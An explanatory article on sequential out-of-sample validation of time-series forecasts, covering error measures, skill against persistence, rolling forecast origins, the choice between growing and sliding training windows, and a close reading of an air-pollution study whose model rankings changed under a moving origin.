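# Sequential out-of-sample validation of forecasting models and Tashman's case for several test periods

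## What it means to test a forecast on later data

Sequential out-of-sample validation measures how well a model forecasts a time series, a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or daily temperature. The forecaster fits the model to the earlier part of the record, forecasts the later part without looking at it, and compares the forecasts with what happened. The later part is called "out of sample" because it played no role in the fitting, while the earlier part is "in sample". The test is sequential because the forecaster always fits the model to data older than the data used to test it.

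### The parts of a test

A shop has monthly sales figures from January 2021 to December 2025, and its owner wants a forecast for 2026. She cannot check that forecast until the year is over, but she can pretend today that the record stops in December 2024 and forecast 2025 from there. December 2024 is then the forecast origin, the last time point whose data she may use. The 48 months up to the origin are the training window, the data to which she fits the model, and the twelve months of 2025 are the test period. The horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the month being forecast, so the forecast for March 2025 has $h = 3$.

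Write $T$ for the origin, $y_{T+h}$ for the value that occurred and $\hat y_{T+h|T}$ for the forecast of it. The forecast error is

$$e_{T+h} = y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h|T}.$$

If the owner forecast 1,150 items for March and sold 1,200, the error is 50.

Her real interest is in the error of the forecast that she will make at the end of 2025, which nobody can know yet. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe the usual substitute. Out of $T$ observations the forecaster keeps the first $R$ for fitting, which leaves $P = T - R$. At each origin from $R$ to $T-1$ she forecasts the next value by the same method that she means to use at $T$. The average

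$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}\left(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1}\right)^2$$

then serves as an estimate of the expected squared error of the forecast still to come. It is only an estimate, and it can be a poor one if $P$ is small or if next year turns out unlike the years in the test.

Critics of the M-Competition, a contest of forecasting methods on 1,001 series published in 1982, objected that the test period had already happened, so the exercise was not a real forecast. Armstrong (2001) recounts in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that Spyros Makridakis responded by running the next contest before the events occurred, and the findings were similar. Armstrong takes this as support for withholding data when the method is a mechanical extrapolation. He is more doubtful about using it to test human judgement, because experts find it hard to forget what they know.

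### Loss, error measures and skill

A loss is the penalty that the forecaster attaches to an error. The two most common losses are the square of the error and its absolute size. Averaged over $n$ forecasts, they give the mean absolute error and, after a square root that restores the original units, the root mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}.$$

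The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, works through ten daily temperature forecasts that missed by 6, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 degrees. Their mean absolute error (MAE) is 2.8 degrees and their root mean squared error (RMSE) is 3.2 degrees. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses more weight. The 6-degree miss contributes 36 of the 100 in the sum of squared errors, but only 6 of the 28 in the sum of absolute errors.

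The choice of loss also changes what counts as the best forecast. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. The two differ for a shop that occasionally receives a huge order. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, criticise researchers who fit their new model with absolute loss and its rivals with squared loss, then rank them all by MAE.

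A loss function can penalize errors in one direction more than in the other. Clark and McCracken list one such loss, the linex loss $\exp(\alpha e) - \alpha e - 1$, which for positive $\alpha$ penalizes a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high. That might suit a shop owner who loses customers when the shelves are empty. Armstrong would rather have forecasters supply unbiased forecasts and leave such consequences to whoever makes the decision.

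Armstrong also criticizes the RMSE. He and a colleague ranked eleven methods on one small group of series, then on another, and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.2 for the RMSE and above 0.5 for measures that compare each error with that of the persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed. The RMSE did poorly partly because a few series with large numbers can dominate the result. In one reanalysis of the M-Competition, five of the 1,001 series determined which method appeared to win. A test on a single shop's sales avoids this scale problem, but the RMSE remains sensitive to outliers.

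An MAE of 2.8 degrees says little until one knows how hard the weather was to forecast. Hence the idea of skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference. Relative to persistence, the skill of a model at horizon $h$ is

$$\text{Skill}(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{model}}(h)}{\text{Err}_{\text{persistence}}(h)},$$

where Err is the MAE, the RMSE or a similar average. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than persistence, and a negative value means worse. In the temperature example the observations were −1, 8, 12, 13, 18, 10, 16, 19, 23 and 24 degrees. Repeating each day's reading as the next day's forecast gives an MAE of 4.6 degrees over the last nine days, against 2.4 for the actual forecasts on the same days. If those were next-day forecasts, their skill was about 0.46. The WMO guide warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples, and nine days is a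 very small one.

Persistence can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, no method can do better on average. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and found an RMSE of 0.96 for persistence, 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest. Real series often behave much like random walks over short horizons. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, tested a classical seasonal model on daily dust and soot levels in the Spanish city of Elche. Its skill over persistence was 0.027 one day ahead and 0.203 six days ahead. They also propose summarizing a model by the longest horizon at which its skill is still positive. By that measure, a model that does worse than persistence one day ahead but better a week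 ahead gets the top score, so it is safer to look at the skill at each horizon.

For the shop, persistence may be too weak a benchmark. If December is the Christmas peak, a forecast that January will match December will be too high. The same month of the previous year is a fairer benchmark.

### Why a close fit to the past is weak evidence

Without a test period, choosing the model that follows the known data most closely can lead to poor forecasts, as the United States census shows. MathWorks' *Predicting the US Population* gives the ten counts from 1910 to 2000, and Moler (2024), in *A Sixty-Year Old Program for Predicting the Future*, gives the 2010 count, 308.7 million. The table shows least-squares polynomials fitted to the ten counts, with persistence for comparison. All figures are in millions.

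| Curve | Average miss, 1910–2000 | Forecast for 2010 | Miss in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.6 | 290.1 | 18.7 |
| Degree 3 | 2.5 | 309.2 | 0.5 |
| Degree 6 | 1.4 | 371.7 | 63.0 |
| Degree 9 | 0 | 851.1 | 542.4 |
| Persistence | – | 281.4 | 27.3 |

The curve of degree 9 has ten coefficients for ten counts, so it passes through every count exactly. It bends sharply to do this, and no data constrain it beyond the last count. Its forecast misses by about twenty times as much as persistence. The cubic's forecast was very good, but the column of past misses gives no reason to prefer it to the two curves below it, which fit the past counts better. One good forecast from one origin also doesn't prove much. Moler regards polynomials of any degree as unsuitable for this task.

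A flexible model fits well partly because it follows chance patterns in the sample. Armstrong illustrates this with data taken entirely from a table of random numbers. In his example, a fictitious analyst tried thirty possible predictors of snack sales in 31 countries, kept eight and dropped three outliers. The adjusted R² of the resulting model, roughly the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.85.

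The pattern also holds in real forecasting, but less starkly. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, puts the correlation between how well a model fits and how well it forecasts at about 0.2 for the first three steps ahead. It drops towards 0.1 by the fifth step and to zero by the twelfth. One study that Armstrong cites found a rank correlation of 0.49 one step ahead and 0.2 six steps ahead using percentage errors, but correlations around zero, several of them negative, using the RMSE. Fit is therefore a weak guide to forecast accuracy, especially at long horizons, though a model that cannot account for any of the past is unlikely to be useful.

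### When the process changes

Overfitting is one reason for the gap between fit and forecast. The other is that the world moves on. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. In the strict version that Hewamalage and colleagues use, the joint distribution $F$ of any run of neighbouring values stays the same however far one shifts the run:

$$F(y_t, \dots, y_{t+n}) = F(y_{t+\tau}, \dots, y_{t+n+\tau}) \quad \text{for all } \tau \text{ and } n.$$

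Few business series are stationary. Steady growth makes a series non-stationary, and so does a December peak. A forecaster can often remove such regular patterns by modelling the change from the previous month or from the same month a year earlier. Without this step, some machine-learning models fail badly once the values leave the range of the training window, because they can hardly forecast a number larger than any they were fitted to.

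A structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, is harder to deal with. It often appears as a sudden shift in level. Suppose a competitor opens across the street from the shop in July 2024, and monthly sales drop from around 1,200 items to around 900 and stay there. No model fitted to data up to June could have predicted the drop. Makridakis reports a symptom of such changes. In one study, 17% of outcomes one step ahead and 26% of outcomes six steps ahead fell outside intervals that should have missed only 5%.

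The record does not always show clearly that a change has happened. Makridakis plots inflation-adjusted copper prices over four spans of increasing length. Prices seem to fall over the shortest span, stay constant over the next, and rise over the third, while the full record since 1800 suggests a long decline.

This is why time order matters in a test. Outside forecasting, the standard method is cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the others, regardless of dates. If the shop owner did this with randomly chosen months, November 2024 might be in the test data while October and December 2024 were used for fitting. The model would then already reflect the lower sales that followed the competitor's arrival, which a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known about. Using information from after the origin is a form of leakage and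 usually makes a model look better than it is. For this reason, *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a comparison of models on 38 houses, rejects a random split of days and scores every model on the final year of data.

### Several names for one practice

Different fields arrived at this kind of test separately and still use different names for it. Forecasting researchers call it out-of-sample evaluation, or a rolling origin when the origin moves forward and new forecasts start from each position. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) uses "walk-forward method" as another name for the rolling origin. In finance the usual word is backtesting, or sometimes "walk-forward backtesting", as in *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026). (Backcasting means forecasting backwards, from recent data to earlier years, and is a different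 procedure.) Economists say pseudo-out-of-sample forecasting, with "pseudo" indicating that the outcomes were already on record. Researchers who work on data streams call it "prequential evaluation". The statistician Rob Hyndman prefers "time series cross-validation", and explains in a post on R-bloggers (2011) that he sees it as the natural counterpart of leaving out one observation at a time in data without a time order.

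The word "rolling" causes the most confusion. With a rolling origin, the point where the forecasts start moves forward. With a rolling window, more clearly called a "sliding window", the training data have a fixed length, so the oldest observations drop out as new ones come in. The shop owner may move her origin from December 2024 to January 2025 and still train on everything since January 2021, which gives her a rolling origin and a growing window. The function described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* always moves the origin but uses a rolling window only if the user asks for one. *conformalForecast* (2026), a newer R package, works the same way.

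Papers don't use "rolling" and "fixed" consistently. Clark and McCracken distinguish recursive, rolling and fixed schemes. The forecast origin moves in all three, and "rolling" describes only the estimation window. In their fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the coefficients only once. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) instead uses "fixed" as the opposite of "expanding", for a window of constant length, which is nearly what Clark and McCracken call rolling.

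In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, a review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Leonard Tashman (2000) observed that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures they used, but had never formally analysed how they carried out the tests. This made their studies difficult to replicate or compare. Tashman treated the origin, the window, where to split the series and whether to re-estimate the coefficients as separate decisions, and he favoured using more than one test period.

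## From one test at the end of the series to a moving forecast origin

In the simplest out-of-sample test, the forecaster cuts the series once, near its end, and makes every forecast from that point. This is called fixed-origin evaluation, and the 1982 M-Competition is a well-known example. According to Forecast Pro, a forecasting software company that entered two of the later M competitions, Makridakis and his colleagues held back the last 6 values of each annual series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series. They fitted each method to the remaining data, forecast the held-back values, and calculated an error for every method, series and horizon. They tested twenty methods on all 1,001 series and three others on a subset of 111.

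The M-Competition averaged errors over 1,001 series, but a forecaster with only one series gets far fewer errors from the same design. If she holds back 18 months, she has one error for each horizon from one to eighteen months, all from a single origin. Forecast Pro calls the result a "snapshot" and considers it the most significant weakness of the M-Competition's method. Splitting the series just before a dramatic event can give completely different results from splitting it just after.

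With a fixed origin, the forecaster also cannot separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the date. Suppose the shop's sales were exactly 1,200 in every month until a competitor opened in July 2024, and exactly 900 from then on. The owner's persistence forecasts from December 2023 are perfect for the first six months and miss by 300 in each of the next six. The errors start seven months ahead because the competitor opened in that month, but she might conclude that persistence works up to half a year ahead and fails beyond that.

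### Where to cut the series

With a single cut, the owner cannot use the same month for both fitting and testing. She wants forecasts up to twelve months ahead, so she has to hold back at least twelve months to check the longest. Holding back 24 of her 60 months would give a broader test, but it would leave only 36 months for fitting, with three Decembers from which to estimate the Christmas peak. The model she will use for 2026 can draw on all 60 months, so the test would measure a weaker model and probably overstate the final model's error. If she cuts late instead, the tested model is close to the final one, but she gets few errors and their average can be far off by chance.

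The length of the test period also affects how much each season counts. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* uses test periods of 364 days for daily data and 52 weeks for weekly data. Both cover about a year, and 364 days is exactly 52 weeks, so every day of the week counts equally. An eighteen-month test, as in the M-Competition, includes six calendar months twice and the other six once. If a method forecasts autumn badly, those errors may be counted once or twice, depending on when the series ends.

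Where the training data ends may matter little if the test dates stay the same. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models of daily air pollution at 425 European monitoring stations. They moved the end of the training data one and three months earlier and later, and scored the same dates each time. The most accurate model changed at only 0.8% of the stations.

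A researcher can also try several cuts and report the one that favours her model. Fixing the cut in advance guards against this, and using many origins reduces what she can gain by choosing among cuts.

### Moving the origin forward

In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster repeats the test from later and later origins. The idea goes back at least to Armstrong and Grohman's *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972), which Hewamalage and colleagues count among the first detailed descriptions of it.

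Armstrong and Grohman compared three ways of forecasting air travel in the United States. Using data up to 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figures for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and continued in this way until only 1968 was left. This gave 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts per method, where a fixed origin would have given six. The average error was 5.8% for an econometric model based on factors such as fares, income and flight speed, 19.3% for an extrapolation of past growth, and 28.1% for forecasts by experts at the Federal Aviation Administration. The econometric model's advantage was larger at longer horizons. However, the comparison six years ahead uses only one forecast from each method, and all 21 forecasts cover the same six years.

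The procedure today is much the same:

1. Choose the first origin, leaving enough data before it to fit the model.
2. Fit the model to the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the next $H$ values, where $H$ is the longest horizon of interest.
4. Subtract each forecast from the value that occurred, and record the error under its horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by a chosen step, and add the values that have become available to the data.
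6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no later values remain, then average the errors at each horizon.

Step 2 does not require a full refit every time. Armstrong and Grohman kept the coefficients of their econometric model fixed as the origin moved, and the Forecast Pro software does the same. Step 5 does not specify whether the oldest data stay in the training window.

Placing the first origin involves the same trade-off as placing a single cut, but the trade-off is milder because later origins have more data behind them. The step between origins can be a single period or longer. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of retail forecasting models, treats it as a separate setting. A longer step saves computing time, since a model that takes an hour to fit would take two days at 48 origins.

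A step that matches a seasonal cycle can distort the results. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, the 48 origins are seven days apart and all fall on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead score measures only how well the models forecast Mondays. A step of eight days would have spread the origins over the whole week.

The forecaster also has to decide what to do near the end of the series, where forecasts run past the last known value. The R Project hosts a guide to a rolling-origin function by Yves Sagaert and Ivan Svetunkov that shows two options for a series of 25 observations with forecasts up to three steps ahead. The forecaster can keep every forecast complete by moving the origin from observation 15 to observation 22, which gives eight origins and 24 errors. Or she can move it from observation 17 to observation 24 and accept that the last two forecasts are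 incomplete, which gives eight origins with 8 one-step errors, 7 two-step errors and 6 three-step errors. The second option gives three fewer errors but two more observations for fitting at the first origin, which can help with short series. The guide warns against directly comparing errors from the two versions, because they come from different origins.

### Counting the errors

If a series has $N$ observations, the first origin comes after observation $R$, and the origin moves one step at a time, there is an $h$-step error for every origin from $R$ to $N-h$. Their number is

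$$n_h = N - R - h + 1.$$

The first 48 months of the shop's record end in December 2024. If the forecast origin starts after month 36 and moves forward one month at a time, there are 12 one-step errors, 7 six-step errors and 1 twelve-step error. All twelve horizons together give 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 errors, compared with 12 from a fixed origin at month 36. The table shows how the count changes with the settings.

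| First origin after | Longest horizon | Step | Incomplete forecasts | Origins | One-step errors | Errors at longest horizon | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 36, fixed | 12 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Month 36 | 12 | 1 | kept | 12 | 12 | 1 | 78 |
| Month 36 | 6 | 1 | kept | 12 | 12 | 7 | 57 |
| Month 36 | 6 | 1 | dropped | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Month 36 | 3 | 3 | dropped | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
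| Month 24 | 12 | 1 | dropped | 13 | 13 | 13 | 156 |

Moving the origin adds errors at the longest horizon only if the test period is longer than that horizon. In a 48-month series with the first origin after month 36, there is one twelve-step error whether or not the origin moves. Starting a year earlier gives 13, but then the first model has only two years of data.

The total also exaggerates how much the owner has learned, because forecasts from neighbouring origins cover many of the same months and their errors tend to rise and fall together. In the simplified version of the shop's sales, persistence forecasts from each of the seven origins from December 2023 to June 2024 miss every month from July to December by 300. These misses make up 42 of the 78 errors and all have the same cause.

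### Averaging within each horizon

Those 78 errors also show why a forecaster should average within each horizon before combining horizons. At one step ahead, only the forecast for July misses, so the mean absolute error is 300 ÷ 12 = 25. At six steps ahead, six of the seven forecasts miss and the average is 257. At twelve steps ahead, it is 300. Averaging all 78 errors together gives 162, which is far from the average at any of these three horizons.

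The pooled figure also gives the shortest horizon twelve times the weight of the longest, because 12 of the 78 errors are one-step errors and only one is a twelve-step error. If the owner averages within each horizon and then weights all twelve horizons equally, she gets 212 instead of 162. Equal weights aren't always right either. If she orders stock three months ahead, the three-month error matters most, and she can only look at it if she has kept it separate.

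Pooling does less harm when every origin gives a complete set of forecasts. In the study of household electricity, each of the 48 origins gives a forecast for each of the next 30 days, so every horizon has the same number of errors. The scores cover the next day, the first seven days and all 30 days.

Averages within a horizon can still mislead if there are few origins. In a small example, the R Project guide draws 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, then forecasts up to three steps ahead from eight origins. The average absolute error, as a share of the series mean, is 3.6% at one step, 3.9% at two steps and 4.8% at three. Because the numbers are independent draws, no horizon is harder to forecast than another, and even the best possible forecast would have an average error of about 8% in the long run. By chance, the eight origins made the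 model look about twice as accurate as it could be and made its accuracy appear to fall at longer horizons, as it usually does with other series.

### Data streams, blocks and gaps

When a series has no fixed end, as with data from a sensor or a payment system, the forecaster wants a running measure of accuracy. Researchers who work on such data streams use the prequential, or test-then-train, form of the test, in which the model is tested on its forecast of each new value and then trained on that value. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, note that the length of the series is not known in advance in this setting and that the evaluation continues as the data arrive.

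A plain average over the whole history would respond slowly if the model began to fail. João Gama and colleagues, whose work Cerqueira and colleagues cite, therefore recommend a form of forgetting. One method is to calculate the average loss over recent values only. Another is a fading factor $\alpha$, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of older losses:

$$\bar L_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-i}L_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-i}},$$

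where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th value. With $\alpha = 0.99$, a loss from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one.

Retraining after every value can take a lot of computation, so forecasters often run the same test in blocks. Cerqueira and colleagues illustrate this with a series split into five. The model trains on the first block and forecasts the second, then trains on the first two and forecasts the third, and so on until the last block. The shop has five years of data, so its blocks could be calendar years. The owner would fit the model four times and test it on 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2022 test would be weak, because one year of data is not enough to tell which rises and falls repeat every year.

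Cerqueira and colleagues also describe a version called repeated holdout, in which the forecaster picks the origins at random, trains on a stretch of data before each one and tests on a stretch after it. The test periods may overlap.

In a further variant, the forecaster leaves a gap between the training and test data to make them more independent. Neighbouring values in a series are usually alike, and a model that forecasts from the last twelve months will use some of its latest training values as inputs for its first test forecasts. However, this overlap also exists in real use. If the owner will know December's sales when she forecasts January, a test that withholds December is harder than her real task. A gap is most useful when it matches a real delay. If the shop's accounts take two months to close, she won't have December's figure when she forecasts January, so the test should not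 use it.

### A study where the two tests disagreed

The Elche study looks like an example of what a moving origin can reveal. García Crespi and colleagues forecast the city's PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) one to seven days ahead. Their main candidate was XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Their classical seasonal model was SARIMA, which forecasts from recent values, recent errors and a repeating weekly pattern.

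The researchers first split the data once, fitting XGBoost to 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022 and testing it on 325 days of 2023. It beat persistence at all seven horizons, with skill between 0.231 and 0.299. The forecasts started from many different days of 2023, so this was not strictly a fixed-origin test, but the model was fitted only once.

They then moved the forecast origin forward month by month and let the training window grow. The first training window covered 2017 to 2019, and the tests covered 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly folds, each a round of training and testing. XGBoost's average skill one day ahead fell to −0.192. It was −0.022 at three days, close to zero at two and four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 from five to seven days. One day ahead, XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 folds, and its median skill was also negative. SARIMA had positive skill at every horizon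 and beat XGBoost at each one.

García Crespi and colleagues conclude that the single cut overstated the usefulness of XGBoost and that the moving origin reversed the ranking of the models. But they never ran SARIMA on the single cut, so there was no earlier ranking of SARIMA and XGBoost to reverse. The moving origin changed only the comparison between XGBoost and persistence at short horizons.

Even that change has more than one possible explanation. The single cut tested only 2023, while the folds covered 2020 to 2023. The earlier folds had less training data, some of it patchy (only about half the days in 2017 had usable readings), and they included the pandemic. Comparing the 2023 folds with the single cut's 2023 results would have removed this difference, but García Crespi and colleagues do not report the 2023 folds separately.

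The way they average skill may also play a part. In the text, they calculate skill for each monthly fold and then take the mean. Suppose persistence misses by 2 in a calm month and by 10 in a stormy one, while the model misses by 4 and 7. The model's skill is −1 in the first month and 0.3 in the second, so its mean skill is −0.35. But its total error is 11 against 12 for persistence, which gives a skill of 0.08. Calm months can lower the mean in this way. At one day ahead, though, 34 folds had no positive skill, so a few extreme months are probably not the whole explanation.

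Their printed algorithm may also give persistence an advantage. At each origin $t$, persistence uses the value for day $t$, but the models use data only up to day $t-1$. If the program they ran does the same, persistence had one more day of information, which matters most at the shortest horizon. SARIMA still kept a small positive skill despite this handicap. XGBoost would have had the same handicap, so it would not explain SARIMA's lead over XGBoost.

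Monahan and da Silva tested whether the result held more widely. They used the same three methods at the 425 European stations and at 365 monitors in the United States. Both tests scored forecasts for the same dates, one to seven days ahead from the start of each month in the last two years of the data. In one test they fitted the models once, and in the other they refitted them every month. The best model differed between the two tests on at least four of the seven horizons at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. At 271 further European stations, which they had set aside until the design was final, the figure was 20.3%. When they compared nine models instead of three at the original European stations, the figure rose from 35.3% to 60.2%.

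Many of these changes were between models of nearly equal accuracy. Monahan and da Silva found a statistically significant difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 stations, and rankings moved more at the other 342. Still, the choice of test had a larger effect than smaller choices of procedure, such as shifting the monthly refitting date by fifteen days, which changed the best model at 4.9% of the European stations. In the single-fit test, the training data in Europe ended a median of 637 days before the test began, but closing this gap made little difference to how much the rankings disagreed.

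Their most useful finding for judging the Elche study came from an early mistake. They measured disagreement between two rankings on a scale from 0 for identical to 2 for completely reversed. Rankings from the two types of test differed by 0.801 on average. In their first attempt, shifting the refitting date produced a difference of 0.721, but the shift had also changed which days they scored. When they kept the scored days the same, the difference fell to 0.230. García Crespi and colleagues changed both the type of test and the days it covered, so their comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

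Monahan and da Silva also repeated the analysis for Elche itself, using the European Environment Agency's version of the station's data. XGBoost's one-day skill with a moving origin was 0.128 instead of −0.192. When they filtered out more days to resemble the original data, this skill fell to −0.148, but SARIMA did not regain its lead. They then tried 30 calendars for refitting the models, and the choice of calendar accounted for 88.5% of the variation in one-day skill among the settings they tested.

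## Growing and sliding training windows

As the forecast origin moves forward, the training window can either grow or slide, and this choice can greatly change a model's forecasts.

### One step of each window

If the observations are numbered from 1 and $t$ is the origin, a growing window holds observations $1, \dots, t$, and a sliding window of length $w$ holds observations $t-w+1, \dots, t$. The table shows both windows as the shop owner moves her origin forward by one month.

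| Origin | Growing window | Sliding window, $w = 36$ |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 ($t = 48$) | Months 1–48 (January 2021 to December 2024) | Months 13–48 (January 2022 to December 2024) |
| January 2025 ($t = 49$) | Months 1–49 (January 2021 to January 2025) | Months 14–49 (February 2022 to January 2025) |

When the origin moves by more than one step, a sliding window drops as many observations as it adds. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, a study of daily interest rates on United States government bonds, the sliding window holds 1,044 business days, about four years, and each move adds five days and drops five. The study's growing window starts with the same 1,044 days and is nearly twelve times as long by the end of the 47-year record.

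*An Infra-Structure for Performance Estimation and Experimental Comparison of Predictive Models* (2014), which introduces an R package, describes growing and sliding windows as alternative ways to bring new data into a model between forecasts. How often to re-estimate the coefficients is a separate choice.

### More data against older data

Because the data are noisy, a model's coefficient estimates become more precise with more observations. But if the process that generates the data has changed, older observations bias the estimates. A simple model that forecasts the next value as the mean of the last $w$ observations shows this trade-off.

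Suppose first that the series is a constant mean plus independent noise with variance $s^2$, and that the forecast is the average of the $w$ observations in the training window. The unpredictable noise in the next value adds $s^2$ to the expected squared error, and the error in estimating the mean adds $s^2/w$. The total, $s^2(1 + 1/w)$, falls as $w$ grows, so the longest window is best.

Now suppose that the mean shifted by $d$ at some point and that only the last $m$ observations follow the shift. A window longer than $m$ contains $w - m$ old observations, each of them off by $d$ on average. The forecast is then off by the share of old observations times $d$. Adding the square of this bias gives

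$$\text{expected squared error} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{w}\right) + \left(\frac{w-m}{w}\right)^2 d^2 \qquad \text{for } w \ge m.$$

The table shows the result for $s = 1$ and $m = 20$.

| Shift in the mean | $w = 20$ | $w = 40$ | $w = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($d = 0$) | 1.050 | 1.025 | 1.010 |
| Small ($d = 0.25$) | 1.050 | 1.041 | 1.050 |
| Large ($d = 1$) | 1.050 | 1.275 | 1.650 |

After the small shift, the window of 40 does better than the window of 20 even though half of its data predate the change, so some data from before a small break can help. After the large shift, every observation from before the change adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise.

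The best window follows from the formula. Write $q$ for the share of old observations, so that $w = m/(1-q)$. The part of the error that depends on the window is then $s^2(1-q)/m + q^2d^2$, and it is smallest at

$$q = \frac{s^2}{2md^2}.$$

For $d = 0.25$, the best share of old observations in the window is 40%, or about 13 alongside the 20 new ones, and the expected squared error is 1.040. For $d = 1$, the best share is 2.5%, or about half an observation. If the shift is smaller than about 0.16, the formula gives a share above 100%, so the forecaster should keep all the old observations.

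Keeping too much old data can raise the error far more than discarding too much. After the small shift, the best window lowers the error by only about 1% compared with discarding all the old data, while keeping 100 observations after the large shift raises it by 57%. For the shop, suppose that the noise in monthly sales has a standard deviation of 100 items and that the competitor's arrival cut the mean from 1,200 to 900. In December 2024 the owner has six months of data since the drop. Ignoring the Christmas peak, the root mean squared error is 281 items when the forecast is the mean of all 48 months, 183 with the last twelve months, and 108 with the last six.

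Shortening the window increases forecast error more when the model has more to estimate. If the owner calculates a separate average for each calendar month, each average rests on only $w/12$ values, and in a stable series the expected squared error is $s^2(1 + 12/w)$. With $s = 1$, that is 1.33 for a window of 36 months and 1.20 for 60 months, a difference of 0.13, compared with about 0.01 for the single average. She might therefore want a short window for the level of sales and a long one for the seasonal pattern, which a single window cannot provide.

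In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) prove similar results for regression models. They assume that the predictors are independent of the noise at all dates, which rules out models that forecast a series from its own past. Under that assumption, the best share of old data is larger when the break is small and when few observations have followed it. Their formula gives the same $q$ as above if the noise stays constant.

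They also allow the noise to change at the break. The noisier the old data are relative to the new data, the less useful they are. In the example with $d = 0.25$, the best number of old observations falls from 13 to 10 if their variance is 1.5 times that of the new ones, and to zero if it is twice as large.

### Choosing a window when the break is uncertain

The formula requires the date and size of the break, which a forecaster rarely knows. She can test for a break and estimate its date, but small breaks are hard to detect, and so are breaks near the end of the record, which matter most for the next forecast. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011) point out in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* that standard tests have to assume that the last 5% to 15% of the sample contains no break.

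Pesaran and Timmermann compare several ways around the problem. The obvious one is to estimate the date of the break and use only the data after it. Another is to estimate the size of the break as well and apply the formula. Their remaining methods look for a good window without measuring the break:

- **Cross-validated length.** The forecaster sets aside the latest observations, a quarter of the sample in their simulations. For each possible start of the training window, she runs a rolling-origin test over this stretch and calculates the mean squared error. She then uses the start with the lowest error. Although they call this cross-validation, it keeps the data in time order.
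- **Weighting.** She makes a forecast from every possible start and averages them, with weights inversely proportional to the mean squared errors from the same test.
- **Pooling.** She averages the forecasts from all the starts with equal weights, which requires no test.

She can apply each of the three to every possible window start or only to those up to an estimated break date. All three require a minimum window length, set at 10% of the sample in the simulations, because a forecast based on a handful of observations can be very inaccurate. The length of the test stretch is also a compromise, because a long stretch favours windows that did well some time ago and a short one makes the ranking depend heavily on chance.

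Pesaran and Timmermann simulated a series that depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second series. They used samples of 100 and 200 observations, placed the break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and repeated each setting 5,000 times. The table gives the mean squared error of the next forecast, relative to that of a model fitted to all the data, for a break halfway through 100 observations. The last three columns use every possible start.

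| What changes at the break | Only data after the estimated break | Cross-validated length | Weighting | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.014 | 1.030 |
| Effect of the second series rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.825 |
| Effect of the second series rises from 1 to 2 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.546 |
| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4 | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.023 | 1.039 |

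Guarding against a break when there was none raised the error by 1% to 3% here, while ignoring a large break roughly doubled it. Pooling did best after the smaller break, which the test often missed or misdated. After the larger one, finding the break and dropping all earlier data worked better. When only the noise changed, using all the data was best because the same coefficients still applied to the old observations.

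The method that applies the formula did slightly worse than dropping the old data whenever the coefficients changed, even in simulations where it received the true date of the break. It still had to estimate the size of the break, and these estimates were poor. Errors in the estimated date can also blur the comparison. With a large break at observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was 62, so a window that should have held 25 observations held nearly 40. The theoretical case for keeping some old data is sound, but these simulations offer little support for calculating exactly how much. Pesaran and Timmermann consider it more robust to estimate a break date and then cross-validate the window length.

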